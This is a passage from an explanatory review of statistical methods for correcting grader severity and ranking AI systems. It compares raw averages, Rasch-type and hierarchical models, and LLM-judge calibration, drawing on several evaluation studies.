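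Both graders rated both systems, so the ratings can also be used to correct for the difference in severity. The strict grader gives A an average of 3.0 and B 2.8, while the lenient one gives them 4.0 and 3.8, so each grader separately puts A 0.2 stars ahead. An ordinary linear regression with one term for the system and one for the grader recovers this gap. Correcting for a constant difference in severity therefore doesn't require thresholds or a hidden scale, which become useful when graders differ in more complicated ways.

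Correcting for severity adds noise, because the severities are themselves estimates. Suppose each system has 100 ratings, and one grader's ratings of one system have a standard deviation of 1 star. The gap between the systems then has a standard error of 0.14 stars without the correction and 0.18 with it. The correction is still worthwhile here, because the corrected averages put A first about 87% of the time and the raw averages almost never do. But if each system had only 10 ratings and the graders differed in severity by 0.3 stars, the correction would increase the typical error in the gap from 0.48 stars to 0.56.

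### OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report a case in which correcting for graders changed which system came first. OpenAI had collected the ratings to compare 19 sources of news summaries. Seventeen were language models, some of which were the same model with different settings. The other two were human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The 15 graders scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

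Agreement between graders was modest, with weighted kappas from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Kappa tends to be low when most ratings are the same, and these graders gave many 7s. Two graders gave a summary the same rating for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ranked the sources in three ways. The partial credit model in the table is a Rasch model with separate thresholds for each question but no terms for graders.

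| Method | Leading language models, in order |
|---|---|
| Average rating | T5; a model trained on news summaries; a larger model trained on human feedback |
| Partial credit model | T5; the larger human-feedback model; the model trained on news summaries |
| Many-facet Rasch model | the larger human-feedback model and a smaller one; T5; the model trained on news summaries |

The many-facet model also ranked the two human-feedback models above the human-written summaries. The paper concludes that raw averages misrepresent the systems, because some sources had lenient graders and others had harsh ones.

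The middle row makes this explanation less convincing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the partial credit model to the graders' average ratings, rounded to whole numbers, so it couldn't correct for any grader's severity. The resulting scores still moved a human-feedback model up a place. So at least part of the change in ranking came from switching to a latent scale, not from adjusting for graders.

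There may also have been little imbalance to correct. According to the paper, most graders rated all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a strict grader would have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. But the coverage can't have been complete, because rating every summary of all 639 articles just once would have produced 12,141 sets of ratings, and the paper reports 6,312 ratings. A table of how many summaries each grader rated from each source would show whether strict graders rated some sources more often than others.

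### Nineteen separate scales

A bigger problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the many-facet model 19 times, once for each source. They also tried a single model with the source as an extra term, but couldn't identify its parameters from the data.

The zero must be set separately for each of the 19 fits, as with the unlinked batches of answers described earlier. The ratings of T5 alone are not enough to determine how its zero compares with another source's.

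Analysts often choose the zero by setting the graders' average severity to 0. Suppose T5's graders are one unit stricter, on average, than another source's graders. Separate fits would set both averages to 0, so T5's scores would come out one unit too low, which is the error the correction is supposed to remove. The method works if the same graders rated every source and were equally strict with each. But the paper reports that individual graders' severity varied noticeably from source to source. The graders may really have treated the sources differently, or the variation may come from small samples or misaligned zeros.

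Fitting the sources separately also weakens the links between graders. In the full data, two graders may be connected because they rated different summaries of the same article. A fit for one source contains only one summary of each article, so graders are connected directly only when they rated the same summary. The 371 summaries with at least two graders average about 20 per source, while a seven-point scale requires six numbers to describe each grader's severity and thresholds, or up to 90 for a panel of 15. With so few shared summaries, it is hard to tell whether a low rating reflects a bad summary or a harsh grader.

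The raw ranking may still be wrong, and training on human feedback may well have produced the best summaries. But the study has no outside measure of quality, and it doesn't test whether the gaps between the leading models are larger than chance would produce. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, which is fairer than their claim that the raw ranking misrepresents the models.

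### One dimension from four questions

The many-facet model also assumes that all four questions measure one quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked this within each source. Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.85 and was never below 0.77. A one-factor model had an average comparative fit index of 0.9996, where 1 is the best possible value. Its root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) had a median of 0.047 but reached 0.155 for one source. An RMSEA of 0 is a perfect fit, and values above 0.10 usually count as poor.

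Four questions are too few to test a one-factor model rigorously. The model fits four loadings to the six correlations between the questions, which leaves only two degrees of freedom to detect a poor fit. The questions also overlap by design, because the instructions allowed "overall quality" to cover the other three. A halo effect could also produce the same pattern, as with any single-factor result.

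Even a perfect fit within each source wouldn't show that one score can rank the sources. The copied baseline can hardly contain invented facts, since its sentences come from the article, but it may leave out important points that appear later. A language model could include those points but invent facts. Accuracy and coverage might be correlated within each source, but the ranking of the two sources would still depend on how much weight each question got.

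### Predicting ratings the model has not seen

One way to test a model of graders is to fit it to some of the ratings and see how well it predicts the rest. Cong and colleagues report prediction errors for their Rasch models, but these errors measure how well the models fit the full set of ratings, not how well they predict ratings left out of the fitting.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recommends a form of held-out prediction. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses threshold models with terms for the grader and the AI system. It compares them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict each rating from all the others. In the paper's first example, a researcher and an LLM judge both score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. The model with a grader term predicts the scores clearly better than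 the one without, and shows that the LLM judge is stricter.

In the next example, two systems each answer 50 questions, and both graders score every answer. In the model's estimates, system A is better and the LLM judge is again stricter. Because the grading is balanced, the judge's strictness lowers both systems' scores, so the researcher could see which system was ahead without correcting for it. A model can therefore predict ratings much better than a plain average and still rank the systems in the same order.

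Agreement between graders can also improve without any change in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues simulate graders whose Krippendorff's alpha is below 0, which normally suggests serious disagreement. Removing each grader's average severity raises alpha substantially, because the graders mostly agreed about which answers were better and differed in how strictly they marked them.

A term for each grader's strictness would not correct for an LLM judge that favoured systems from its own developer, because the judge might be no stricter than others on average but still put the wrong system first. *Skewed Score* adds a separate term for each pairing of grader and system, although in its example the evidence for favouritism is inconclusive. The paper is mainly a guide to running such an analysis. All its data are simulated, and it doesn't measure how often the corrected ranking is right when the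 raw one is wrong.

### Comparing scores with an outside standard

Sunkavalli tested corrections against human scores on essays not used for calibration. Before correction, the 12 LLM judges had an average error of 191 points on the 1000-point scale. Shifting each judge's scores by their average difference from the human scores on 100 calibration essays reduced the error to 160. Also adjusting the spread of the scores gave 154, which wasn't clearly better. Matching the whole distribution of each judge's scores to the human distribution gave an error of 178, because this more flexible method overfitted the 100 essays.

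The correction made a large difference to decisions based on a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, a strict judge called Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Calibration reduced that figure to 10%, but it also raised the share of essays wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong.

Subtracting a constant from one judge's scores can't change how that judge ranks the essays, but it can change a comparison between two groups of essays scored by different judges. For example, scores dropped 133 points between two versions of the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false decline almost exactly on average, although a single calibration would typically be off by 6 or 7 points.

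Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli also planned a test of whether correcting for severity would change the ranking of the judges themselves. Sunkavalli estimated the corrections from half the essays and used the other half to measure how well each judge's scores agreed with the human ones. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places after the correction, but the largest change was 0.029 on the kappa scale, and a change had to exceed 0.107 to stand out from chance. The test could have missed smaller effects, but it doesn't support the idea that correcting for severity usually reorders a ranking.

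A more direct test for rankings of AI outputs would calculate raw averages and latent scores from crowdworkers' ratings, then check which came closer to experts' ratings of the same outputs. The summaries that Cong and colleagues studied have ratings from both groups. But if every crowdworker rated every summary, a Rasch model would rank the summaries in the same order as the raw totals. To learn anything about severity, a researcher would then have to delete some ratings so that some summaries had stricter raters than others. Both methods could also rank the summaries badly if crowdworkers and experts value different things.

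### Tests with known answers

Without an expert standard, a researcher can build a system for which it is known in advance how some changes will affect quality. In *CAFE*, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) did this with a program that answers questions by looking up documents. They tested 18 versions of it on 50 questions, and an LLM judge graded each of the 900 answers as wrong, partly correct or fully correct. Versions that couldn't look anything up had to do worse. One component did nothing, so switching it on or off should have had no effect.

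The analysis used a threshold model that allows for some questions being harder than others, and it passed both of Lukassen and colleagues' checks. Looking up documents had by far the largest effect, and the analysis could not distinguish the idle component's effect from chance (p = 0.68). *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* (Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues, 2022) recommends the same type of model for the ratings of words and pictures that psychologists publish for use in experiments.

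Plain averages would have passed the first check too. On a scale from 0 to 2, the versions averaged 0.75 without documents, 1.48 with a basic search and 1.71 with a better one. The same judge scored every version on the same questions, so differences in questions or judges couldn't distort the averages. The test is good evidence that the model detects real effects without producing false ones, but it couldn't show that the model ranks systems better than plain averages do.

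Real data without known answers can't show which method ranks systems better, even when the two methods disagree. On MT-Bench, for example, Katoch and colleagues' correction reversed the order of about one pair of chatbots in ten.

### Models for right-or-wrong answers

Two government institutes have tested related models on benchmarks with answer keys. These benchmarks have no graders to correct for, but the tests show what a model can add when the data are uneven.

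*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, models results at several levels at once, such as questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within subjects. Luettgau and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right but only 47% of 1,257 coding questions. Pooling all the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, because reasoning has over five times as many questions. The HiBayES estimate lies midway between the scores for the two subjects. Averaging the two percentages gives nearly the same number, 66%, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that this wouldn't give a reliable standard error.

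In a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, ordinary t-tests showed that GPT-4o was better on one coding benchmark and one reasoning benchmark. The hierarchical model showed similar differences and kept the same order, while giving a fuller account of the uncertainty. On the coding benchmark, its 95% intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They argue for models that estimate each system's hidden ability and each question's difficulty. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, they tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that the statistical models gave accuracy estimates close to the simple averages, with narrower confidence intervals,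 but required more assumptions.

NIST also separates a system's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Some pairs of systems differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider range. An evaluator could therefore report a clear winner or no winner from the same answers, depending on which accuracy they meant.

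### Repeating the study with other graders

A ranking should also stay the same when the graders change. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with professional translators, who marked the errors in machine translations of 181 documents. The study covered 15 systems for English to German and 13 for English to Chinese. Three translators checked every system's version of each document, which let the researchers simulate many smaller studies by keeping only some of the ratings. They measured how often a second simulated study put every pair of systems in the same order as the first, counting only pairs that the first had found significantly different.

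For English to German, having one translator check all the systems' versions of a document made the rankings about twice as stable as assigning the versions to translators at random. Standardising each translator's scores helped most when the assignment was random or a few translators did most of the work. It often helped only a little when each translator checked all versions of a document and everyone had an equal workload. Riley and colleagues didn't test a Rasch model, but their results fit the example of the strict grader, in which correction matters only if the systems have different mixes of graders.

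A ranking can be stable without being accurate. Ranking systems alphabetically, for example, would give the same order every time, whatever their quality. For English to Chinese, the simulated studies were more stable when a few translators did nearly all the work. Riley and colleagues accept that a design can make rankings more consistent while moving them further from the truth.

Rankings can also depend on which other systems are in the study. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, simulated evaluations with data from the translation competition and found that including very good or very bad systems could change the rankings. Standardising could cause this, since one very bad system lowers the average of every grader who sees it.

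A shared set of outputs helps with this problem, and WMT collected one in 2022, with many graders scoring the same translations from 0 to 100. But *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, which analyses these scores, warns that some errors come from the rating procedure rather than the graders. For example, if a form shows too little context to judge a translation, adjusting for graders' severity won't supply the missing context.

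Riley and colleagues also found that, for a fixed budget, rankings were more stable when one translator checked each translation than when two did and the study covered half as many documents. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish instead advise getting three to five graders per output, because they need to estimate how strict each grader is. That estimate isn't needed when one grader rates every system's answer to the same question, because a constant difference in strictness cancels out of the comparison.
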